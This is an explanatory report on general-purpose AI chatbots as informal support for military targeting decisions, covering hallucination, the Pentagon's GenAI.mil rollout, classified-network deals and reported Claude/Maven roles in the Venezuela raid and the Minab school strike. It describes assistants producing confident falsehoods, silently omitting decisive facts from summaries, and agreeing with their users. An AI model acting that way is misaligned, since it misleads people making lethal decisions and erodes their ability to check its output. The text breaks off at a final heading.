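# General-Purpose AI Assistants as Informal Decision Support in Military and Lethal Decisions

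## General-purpose assistants and how a strike is decided

A general-purpose AI assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model and sold for many tasks rather than a specific military one. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and its rivals include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Most customers use these products for office work such as drafting, summarising and translating. Armed forces also do a great deal of office work, some of which leads to strikes. Chatbots can help staff officers summarise intelligence, draft plans and rank options, although no developer designed one as a weapon.

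This report concerns cases in which a person decides to strike, but part of what that person knows came through a chatbot. These cases are more ordinary than machines that fire on their own, which have often been the focus of public argument about AI in war. Judging how much the chatbot's role matters takes some knowledge of how an assistant produces text and how a military staff turns a commander's aims into a strike.

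### How an assistant produces an answer

A large language model is trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. It first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. People then rate its replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards the replies they prefer. When an officer types a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, given the question and the text produced so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. No step in this process checks whether the text is true. A developer can attach a search engine or a set of documents to give the model better material to work from, but the model still generates its reply in the same way.

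Researchers call a plausible false statement from such a system a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two causes. The first is statistical. A model that cannot distinguish true statements of some kind from false ones will produce some false ones. The second is that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the chance of being right is *p*, a guess scores *p* on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy even when *p* is 0.05. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess would score *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, and "I don't know" would score better whenever *p* was below 0.5. The paper recommends changing how the main tests are scored so that they stop penalizing expressions of uncertainty.

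*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training on their ratings therefore also rewards a confident tone, whether or not the content is right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters favour replies that agree with them. It cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, though the proof gives no error rate for ordinary use. It also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions are right. A model may therefore have a usable estimate of its own uncertainty that does not appear in its written answer.

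A summary can also fail by leaving out the one fact that mattered, even if every sentence in it is true. A reader will not catch the omission by checking each line against the originals, only by reading the originals for what the summary left out.

The same model can reach users by three routes. A soldier can open the consumer app on a phone, where the assistant has no access to military files beyond what the soldier types or attaches. An organisation can buy an enterprise or government version, with administrators, rules on data and often a connection to its own documents. One example is GenAI.mil, the portal of commercial chatbots that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for unclassified work. A software company can also build the model into its own product, as Palantir has done in Maven Smart System, its military data and targeting software. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the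 British defence think tank RUSI, describes Maven as a platform that takes in outside models and puts many tools on one screen. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) names Claude as one of those models. Users of a product with a built-in model may not know which model wrote the text. The routes also differ in what the model can read, who has tested it for the job and what record remains afterwards.

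### The targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out how the US armed forces choose what to attack. It defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them, and it divides the work into six phases, which may overlap. A target can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment or an organisation. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* adds that a target's importance depends on how far it enables enemy actions that the commander needs to affect. The questions to a chatbot in the walk-through below are invented but plausible.

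**Objectives and guidance.** The commander states which kinds of target matter most, which are urgent enough to interrupt other work, and who may approve what. An officer could ask a chatbot to turn six pages of guidance into a list of measurable objectives, or to look for contradictions in a draft order. No specific target is under consideration yet, but later phases will apply these criteria.

In target development, analysts study an enemy system, such as air defence or fuel supply, work out which parts it cannot do without, and open an electronic folder on each candidate target. Intelligence agencies may vet a candidate, an optional step that the Joint Chiefs reserve for targets that carry a high risk of being misdescribed or may also have a civilian use. A board or similar body then validates candidates by checking them against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of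 engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. A chatbot could field many questions at this stage, such as what reports say about who uses a building, which depots would take longest to replace, or whether a site is on the no-strike list. A chatbot without access to the list cannot check whether a site is on it, but may answer anyway.

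During capabilities analysis, specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm beyond the target. Trained and certified staff normally make the collateral damage estimate, and the Joint Chiefs forbid using numbers alone to decide on a strike that endangers civilians. An officer short of time could still ask a general-purpose assistant how many people are likely to be in a two-storey house at night, or which of two bombs would do less damage next door.

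**The commander's decision.** Doctrine calls for summaries at this stage. Target folders are long, so staff condense each one into a target brief and present it alongside the findings on weapons, collateral damage and likely losses. The commander then approves, rejects or amends the draft list of priorities. A chatbot can quickly answer requests such as "Cut this folder to one page" and "Rank these forty targets against the commander's guidance." The page produced by the first request may be most of what the commander ever reads about the target, even though the request sounds clerical.

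**Planning and execution.** Units plan the mission and confirm that the target is still valid. For targets that appear at short notice, they run a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. At this stage, staff might ask a general-purpose assistant whether the morning's report changes anything in the file, or whether two descriptions refer to the same lorry.

In the assessment stage, staff estimate what the strike did to the target and anything around it, and recommend whether to attack again. An officer could have a chatbot draft the assessment from pilots' reports, or ask it whether those reports justify a second strike.

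Planned air strikes run on a 72-hour cycle. In *Beyond Targeting*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) favor using AI to shorten it. Targets that arise within the current day get less time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to these targets but accept a less detailed description before the attack. The temptation to ask an AI assistant for a quick summary is probably strongest in these cases.

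*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) dates the Pentagon's use of machine vision in the targeting cycle to 2021 and describes language models as relative latecomers. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* matches older techniques, such as decision trees and game theory, to the Army's version of the cycle. When a news report attributes a target to "AI", the system may be software that recognises vehicles in drone footage, with no language model involved.

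### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Military decision-support systems date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's broad sense, the term covers any model-based platform that processes data to assist a decision-maker, and a chatbot could qualify. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI decision-support system more narrowly, as one that performs all six functions in the table. The right-hand column applies their definition to a chatbot on its own.

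| Function | A full decision-support system | A stand-alone chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in sensor data, reports and messages in near real time and keeps one knowledge base current | Reads what the user pastes or attaches |
| Generate | Produces information suited to each user's role, such as likely threats for an air defender | Does this, from the material in front of it |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | Writes reports on request |
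| Automate | Prepares and sends formatted orders and reports | Drafts the text |
| Share | Gives authorised users a common picture | Keeps the answer in one user's conversation |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with combat and logistics systems | Leaves the user to copy and paste |

A chatbot on its own therefore fails the test, but Maven, a system that includes the same model, passes it. Enterprise versions of the chatbot that are connected to an organisation's files fall somewhere in between.

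The difference matters because target information goes stale. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs that keep target lists in multiple spreadsheets and slides, which become inconsistent. If one headquarters moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list and another works from last week's copy, civilians may die. A single shared knowledge base is meant to prevent this. Pasting reports into a chatbot recreates the problem, since the assistant works from whatever copy the officer has. Full systems also carry risks. The brief lists hallucination and the danger that users stop cross-checking because they assume the software has already done it.

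Unlike a decision-support tool, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Maven can send a fire order to an artillery unit, but only after a person approves it, so it still counts as decision support. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI often fail against another. For example, the objection that nobody decided applies to autonomous weapons, but a person does decide when using decision support, so criticism there has to address what that person knew and had time to check. Shoker and Dorsey think the AI companies' public promises about autonomous weapons draw attention away from the decision-support tools that the same companies are helping to build.

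### Informal decision support

As a working definition, informal decision support is advice that informs a decision and comes from a tool that nobody designed, tested or approved for that decision. For example, the Pentagon can approve a chatbot for office work, and an officer can use it within the rules, even though nobody has approved it as a source of advice on whom to attack.

An officer might ask an assistant to tidy a memo on moving shells to an artillery unit. If the quantities come from the unit's own reports and the assistant changes only the wording, this use falls outside the definition because the assistant gives no advice. If the officer asks how many shells the unit will need, the use falls within the definition, even though the decision concerns supply. The forecast depends on planned targets, so the decision is linked to killing, but only distantly.

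A summary of reports on a building is harder to classify. It is a targeting-adjacent task, meaning that it feeds the targeting cycle without selecting or approving anything. The officer did not ask for advice and would probably deny having received any. But a summary determines which facts are passed on, and if the people who validate the target read it in place of the reports, it has shaped their decision as much as a recommendation would. It therefore falls within the definition, and it is probably the most important case because it looks so harmless.

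A ranked target list is plainly advice on a lethal decision. Whether it counts as informal decision support depends on the system that produced it. A list from an office chatbot is clearly informal, while an identical list from a system that the armed forces built, tested and approved for ranking targets is formal, though it may still be bad. A commercial model inside Maven is a borderline case. Somebody approved its use there, but the developer did not design it for targeting, and Shoker and Dorsey report that the tests companies use to judge whether a model is safe to sell do not cover military decision support.

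### What the law asks, and an invented case

International humanitarian law, which US doctrine calls the law of war, places three relevant duties on an attacker. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set them out in an appendix on targeting.

*Distinction* means attacking only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects as such. A building becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school may therefore qualify while troops are in it but may no longer qualify after they leave.

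*Proportionality* prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

*Precautions* are the practical steps that reduce harm to civilians: verifying the target, choosing a less dangerous weapon or method, giving a warning where surprise is not essential, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. Shoker and Dorsey point out that technology can raise the standard of precaution required, because a force that can take an extra precaution may have to take it.

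Suppose an officer has ten reports on a walled compound. Nine describe armed men, vehicles and radio traffic. The other, the seventh, describes a market that villagers hold in the courtyard two mornings a week. The officer pastes all ten into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The summary is clear, well organised and correct in every sentence, but it leaves out the market. The officer pastes it into the target file. A lawyer and a collateral damage analyst work from the file, and a commander approves the strike.

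The compound may well have been a military objective even with the market there, so the strike might have satisfied the rule of distinction even if the commander had read every report. Its proportionality is harder to defend, because the commander weighed the military advantage against a civilian presence recorded in the file as nil. Striking on another day or after dark would have been the most helpful precaution and the easiest, but nobody who could order it knew there was a reason to. The case involves no autonomous weapon and no recommendation from the machine. An intelligence agency might have found the seventh report while vetting the target, had anyone thought the compound doubtful enough to request vetting. Otherwise, because the summary was meant to replace reading the ten reports, the omission would be found only if someone read them anyway.

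## How armed forces came to use chatbots in daily work

Soldiers had chatbots on their own phones before most of them had one at work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, thinks this explains why staff adopted the department's own portal so quickly. He told an audience in June 2026 that they already knew what the software could do from using it privately and lacked only access at work (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026).

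### Private accounts

In the best-known case of a senior officer consulting a chatbot, a reporter asked Major General William "Hank" Taylor in October 2025 what questions he put to chatbots. Taylor, who commanded the US Army's forces in South Korea, answered that "chat and I" had become "really close lately". The official record, U.S. Forces Korea's *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript* (2025), does not show that he asked ChatGPT how to fight. He talked about leadership and about "personal decisions" that affect him, his organisation and its readiness, but not about combat or targets. He named no product in that answer, and DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* treats "Chat" as slang for chatbots in general. Earlier in the session he had said that his command regularly used AI to predict supply needs, support intelligence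 work and write weekly reports, but he did not say which of these jobs involved a chatbot.

Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, worries about this kind of use even when no operation depends on it. In *GenAI.mil* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he argues that senior officers are unusually exposed to a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user because they are short of time, their subordinates already tell them what they want to hear, and the chatbot has only their side of a dispute. He cites an Army War College study that found senior Army leaders less willing than the general population to seek out opposing views. Burke's article is an opinion piece that draws much of its evidence from civilian life, so it gives reasons to expect problems but does not document any.

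A second case shows why people keep using private accounts after their employer supplies an approved tool. At a defence industry conference in September 2026, a US official with access to the Pentagon's portal described paying for Claude and working on a computer at home. The official said that twenty minutes there produced as much as four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official did not describe the work, which may have involved nothing sensitive, but the reported time saving is large enough to tempt people with a deadline.

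The government's stated worry about such habits is leaks. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned in June 2026 about "shadow AI", tools that staff use without authorisation. Congress has separately ordered the Pentagon to assess the cybersecurity risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software.

Private use also makes decisions harder to reconstruct afterwards. Burke points out that conversations on government systems are not private and that members of the public can request correspondence held there. Police can obtain a commercial chat log with a warrant, but a commander reviewing a bad decision would not normally know that the log existed. If an officer used a private chatbot account to help form a judgement that later contributed to a strike, the military file would probably contain the officer's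 text with no sign of where it came from.

### The services' own chatbots

Before the Pentagon bought commercial products for everyone, parts of the armed forces built their own chatbots. The Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT in June 2024 as an experiment on the military's unclassified network, for tasks such as writing correspondence, background papers and computer code. The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center developed CamoGPT. These tools kept military data on military systems, which the public ChatGPT could not do. Rules varied by service, but according to DefenseScoop's account of the Taylor roundtable, they shared an emphasis on protecting data, verifying output, and preferring approved, government-developed tools to public ones.

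Few people used the early tools. According to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026), James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said the department had roughly 80,000 generative AI users when the second Trump administration took office. He called the models of that period "homebrew". Michael gives the same figure but dates it to December 2025, almost a year later. Either way, it was under 3 percent of a workforce of about three million.

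### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with a government version of Google's Gemini. Staff learned of it from a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that people in at least one Army office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cleared up the confusion with a memo telling every member of the department to log in, learn the tool and build it into daily work immediately. Arroyo (2025) reports in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that he suggested modest tasks, such as writing documents and conducting research.

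By early February 2026, all but one of the military services had declared GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform, DefenseScoop reported, and by April the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force had all done so. ChatGPT took longer to arrive than Gemini. OpenAI announced its version in February, but security testing ran into the summer, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok for Government only on August 31. Claude was also due to join until a dispute over contract terms between Anthropic and the Pentagon (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

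The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced that the platform had a million unique users after two months. The official count reached 1.3 million by the start of May, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million on July 2. These totals include everyone who has ever used the platform, even someone who tried it once in December and never returned.

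Officials have not always kept that distinction. In June, Michael said that a million and a half people were using AI "every day". This is hard to believe, because Hegseth said that same month that users had entered more than 77 million prompts since launch, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Spread over 1.5 million people and six months, that is about two prompts per person per week. In September, Mazol gave a more plausible estimate that about 500,000 of the 1.7 million people who had used the platform were using generative AI nearly every day. Two days later, Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported a much higher number from another official. The platform cannot have had more users in one week than in its whole history, so one of the two figures must be out of date or count something different. Mazol's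 may have been old, since the department had been quoting 1.7 million since July.

Even by the lowest estimate, several hundred thousand people in the US defence establishment now routinely consult a chatbot. The evidence on how this affects their decisions is much weaker. Michael has said that a report to Congress that once took 200 staff hours can now take five. The department said in a press release that many tasks now take days instead of months. The programme's own sponsors made these claims about speed, and they gave no measure of whether the faster report was as accurate or led to better decisions. Counting prompts cannot settle that either, because a request to fix the grammar of an award citation counts the same as a request to compare two courses of action.

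Most of the reported uses are clerical. Michael mentions job descriptions and reports to Congress. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists summarising policy documents, reviewing contracts and drafting compliance checklists. One defence official prefers Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). In June the Department of War began connecting the portal to GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents.

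Staff have also built agents, which on GenAI.mil are assistants customised for a particular task. DefenseScoop put the number at more than 100,000 in the spring. That figure is little guide to what the agents do or how many are still in use.

Some of the suggested uses are closer to operations. An OpenAI official told Nextgov that Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America, might use ChatGPT Mil to streamline planning and resource allocation, for example in disaster relief. The official also thought logisticians at the regional commands would be natural users, since they have to reconcile supply and maintenance updates and draft transport requirements. The officer in the earlier example could ask ChatGPT Mil how many shells a unit will need, and that would fit the tool's advertised purpose as long as the figures were unclassified.

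The first press release promised free training, but users in December said they had received no training or guidance, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, citing earlier reporting, adds that some found it difficult to balance the tool against their own judgement. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for courses, one in thirty of the users Michael counted, and others were on a waiting list. The Pentagon has since set up a task force, led by two captains, that places technical experts inside operational units. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) lists the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps among the units the task force has helped. Both are combat formations, though the stated aim there is to streamline workflows.

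Burke would like the services to offer optional courses, with promotion points for junior soldiers who complete them, because chatbots are harder to use than they look. He estimates that a chatbot can go from nothing to a 70 percent product in seconds, but a user needs to know the subject well to catch the problems in it. The people who save the most time are therefore often the least able to check the result.

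By September, the complaints had shifted from confusion to missing features. The official who pays for Claude said that GenAI.mil could not connect to other software, work inside an email inbox or let users build agents. The last point seems to conflict with the department's tally of agents, though the official may have meant a more capable kind. Pressure to use the tools has also grown from within. Another official told Vincent that they turn away any staff member who brings in work without running it through AI at least once. The rule is meant to force people to learn the tools, but it also means that every document in such an office will have gone through a chatbot, even if its author saw no use for one.

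In announcing the launch of ChatGPT Mil, the Department of War said that the tool supported "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, but did not specify whether this meant administrative or operational planning. NOTUS asked about operational planning, intelligence analysis, targeting and decisions on the use of force. A Pentagon official replied that the tools were certified for controlled unclassified information, but did not address those activities.

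The question was about purpose, but the reply only gives a rule about data. Certification determines which documents an officer may paste into the chatbot, not what the officer may ask about them. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov on background that they did not want the models on GenAI.mil used for combat, but this is a preference rather than a prohibition, and it is difficult to hold anyone to it because the officials were not named. Michael said in June that the platform was for "the average employee" rather than for the forces fighting under Central Command. However, OpenAI wrote in its February announcement that the safeguards on its GenAI.mil models support "all lawful uses".

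Testing before launch checks whether military data will leak, but not whether the assistant will leave the market out of a summary of ten reports. A former defence official described the process to Nextgov as "arduous", with one agency building the secure environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways that an attacker might break in or the model might get out.

### Classified networks

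Classification probably keeps GenAI.mil away from most targeting work. Target folders and intelligence reports are normally secret or above, so an officer who obeys the rules cannot paste them into a tool certified only for unclassified material. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put a wide range of commercial models on its classified networks, which lowers this barrier.

The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. Early coverage, such as Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026), counted seven, without Oracle. Several of the eight are better known for chips or cloud computing than for chatbots, so the list does not represent eight competing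 assistants. Anthropic's model was at first the only AI model on those networks, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. The Pentagon had already confirmed deals with xAI, OpenAI and Google before the May announcement. Anthropic was not on the new list because of the same contract dispute.

The Pentagon rates cloud systems by "Impact Level", according to how sensitive the data on them may be.

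| Level | Information allowed | Commercial AI | Purpose the Pentagon gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sensitive but unclassified | Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, on GenAI.mil | Planning, policy, logistics, administration and supply research |
| 6 | Secret | Products of the eight companies | "Lawful operational use", including support for decisions |
| 7 | The most highly classified | Products of the eight companies | The same |

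News reports disagree about the last row. Martin writes that both upper levels go no higher than secret, whereas Breaking Defense (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Breaking Defense's version fits better with Mazol's statement in September that the department was going to spread commercial models to the secret network, the top-secret network and the still more restricted special access programmes.

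Four months after the agreements, Mazol described the work as still to come. Some of it had clearly started, since Michael had said earlier that month that about 90 percent of the department's classified AI work, including everything in Maven, had moved from Claude to other models. The pace of the rest may depend on hardware. Classified work cannot run on an ordinary commercial cloud and needs separate data centres cut off from other systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the conference where Mazol spoke that the department did not have enough computing capacity.

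The May announcement's stated aim, to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments", is very different from the wording used for GenAI.mil. On such a network, the officer with ten reports on a walled compound could paste them into a commercial model without breaking any data rule. The summary would be a borderline case of informal decision support, like one from a commercial model inside Maven, because approval for general operational use does not mean that anyone has tested the model on target folders. The agreements expand the data that the models may lawfully be given, but they do not improve the models' advice.

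### Outside the United States

Other armed forces have taken similar routes, but much less is public about them, and hardly any publish user counts. Open models matter more in China, where the army can download a model and run it on its own computers without asking the developer. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, who had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them once others had a copy of the model.

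DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that also publishes its models, later became the more common choice. Reuters found in October 2025 that a number of the army's procurement notices that year named DeepSeek. It also reported a university team's claim that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Tenders and research papers are good evidence of what the Chinese armed forces want, but poor evidence of what a staff officer does on an ordinary day. The claim about speed comes from the system's own designers and deserves the same caution as the Pentagon's.

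The Israeli military used commercial AI products earlier and closer to combat. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that its use of AI services from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen after the Hamas attack of October 2023, to nearly 200 times its previous level by March 2024. According to the report, the military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which analysts could then check against Israel's own targeting systems. Translation is also closely tied to targeting, since an error can change what the people who choose targets believe was said. Microsoft confirmed in May 2025 that it had supplied the military with cloud and AI services, but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza. The usage figures, like the prompt count for GenAI.mil, measure only volume, so they cannot confirm or refute that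 statement.

The public record on AI in Ukraine is mostly about systems other than chatbots, such as software that guides drones or combines sensor data. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in 2023 that the company's software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. He was praising his own company's product, and he was referring to a data platform rather than a chatbot.

Britain and NATO have so far adopted language models mainly as parts of larger systems. In March 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational command, and its announcement listed large language models among the system's applications. That September, the British government announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military planning, targeting and faster decisions. British and NATO officers may therefore first use a commercial model within a system bought for operations, whereas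 most American service members first used one for routine writing such as memos.

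## Assistants in targeting: Venezuela, Iran and the Minab school strike

In early 2026, news reports linked Claude to the January US military raid that captured Venezuela's president and to the US air campaign against Iran that began on February 28. On the campaign's first day, a missile strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Many accounts partly blamed "AI" for the school strike, a term that could refer to several kinds of software inside Maven Smart System, most of which are not language models.

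### What Maven does and what a language model adds

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, set out to combine live data from drones, radar, satellites and text so that troops could find and track targets faster. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests about the work, and Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main products. One is a computer vision model, trained on images and drone video to mark objects such as vehicles in new footage. The other is Maven Smart System itself, which puts all the feeds on one display.

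US forces had Maven's computer vision in Iraq and Syria by December 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. Officials rarely disclose its role in a particular strike. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, they first did so in February 2024, after strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said then that computer vision had helped find the targets.

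The published accuracy figures for Maven also concern image recognition. Air Force Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. The Brennan Center gives the 60 percent figure only for recognising a tank in good weather. These figures date from 2024, and newer models may do better. They are also little help in judging a strike on a building already on file, because its location and description come from a record rather than a camera.

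Those records are kept in databases much older than Maven. The central one, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

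Maven also has workflow software, which pairs targets with weapons and lets users click through the remaining steps of the targeting cycle. Much of a target folder is text, which a language model can summarise or rank on request. An official told the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, that the technology had raised the number of targets US staff could process in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and that language models raised it to as many as five thousand. These figures, which don't measure accuracy, appear in techyes.pages.dev's *Project maven military ai katrina manson* (2026), a repost of an article on the book.

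The most specific public description of a chatbot's possible role came from a defence official in an MIT Technology Review article published on March 12, 2026. The official said staff might give a generative AI system a list of possible targets and ask it to rank them, accounting for factors such as where aircraft are. People would then vet the result. The official offered this as an example and would not confirm that chatbots were being used this way.

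In that example, the chatbot ranks an existing list of targets. The order affects what gets struck first, but someone else wrote the description of each target. "Vetting" the result could mean checking whether the order makes sense or going back to the evidence for each target. Only the second check would catch a mislabeled building, and it takes far longer.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on January 3, 2026. In February, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Axios also reported that the military had used Claude during the operation, not just in preparing for it, but could not establish what the model had done. Anthropic would not say whether any particular operation had involved Claude. The reports do not show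 whether the model translated messages, summarised intelligence or did something closer to targeting, and they do not connect its output to any target or death.

More is on the record about Iran, but the official statements are vague about which AI they mean. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, stated in a sworn declaration that AI had helped the military strike 2,000 separate targets with more than 2,000 munitions in four days. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration was authentic. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose the weapons. Both statements could be true even if computer vision and workflow software did all of this work.

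The claims about Claude in particular come from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used the model to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Washington Post reported that Maven, which included Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, puts the number of suggestions at roughly 1,000 on the first day. US forces also struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so the two counts may have been confused.

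There is good evidence that Claude was in Maven at the time. Emil Michael said in September that everything in Maven had moved to other models, which implies that Claude had been there before. Vincent reported that the department expected to finish moving its other classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Claude was at first the only AI model on classified networks, so any language model that staff used in Maven in late February was very probably Claude.

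It is harder to know what "suggested" means in these reports. A model might find a previously unknown site in raw intelligence, or it might move a site already in a database up a list. In the first case, the model would have much more responsibility for the choice of target.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, posted about the use of AI on March 11, eleven days after the Minab strike. In the post, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, he wrote that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI could cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds.

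### How the Minab strike happened

By late October the Pentagon had not published its investigation of the strike. Most of what the public knows about the American side comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters, especially for a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026. These officials agree that US forces struck the building because their records described it as military.

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a wall separating the school from the base appears between 2013 and 2016. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, reports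 that a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school was also listed online.

At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting its entry. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school. In the invented case of the compound with a market, a summary left out the one report that mattered, whereas here the analyst's report never reached the file.

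The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. Old imagery cannot fully explain the mistake, because a picture from about 2019 would have been newer than the one that showed the playground. If both dates are right, someone who checked the old picture for signs of a school, rather than relying on the database label, could have recognised it.

The preliminary inquiry found that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Peoples Dispatch's *Kill chain*. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then recommended the site for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The software had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to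 minutes, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Erfan writes that some also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab.

This expectation may have been the most damaging part of Maven's role. A paper list could have contained the same wrong entry, but an officer using one knows that it is only as current as the last person's check. If the officer instead believes that the software looks for contradictions, they have a reason to skip the check, even if the software has no such function.

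Two human safeguards might have caught the error. The first is target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a candidate target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone requested formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, said that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts.

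The other safeguard was the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, but they did not assess the site, according to Bloomberg's sources. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut such staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 across the department, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. At ten minutes per target, one person would need about 167 hours, or nearly seven days of nonstop work, to review 1,000 targets.

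The cuts also stopped work on updating the no-strike lists of protected sites. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian protection centre in 2024, told the Associated Press that the lists were well known there to be out of date. So the lists, like the target database, were already unreliable before the cuts. A fully staffed team might still have missed the school, but its members would have had the time and the duty to ask what the building was.

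### The morning of the strike and the death toll

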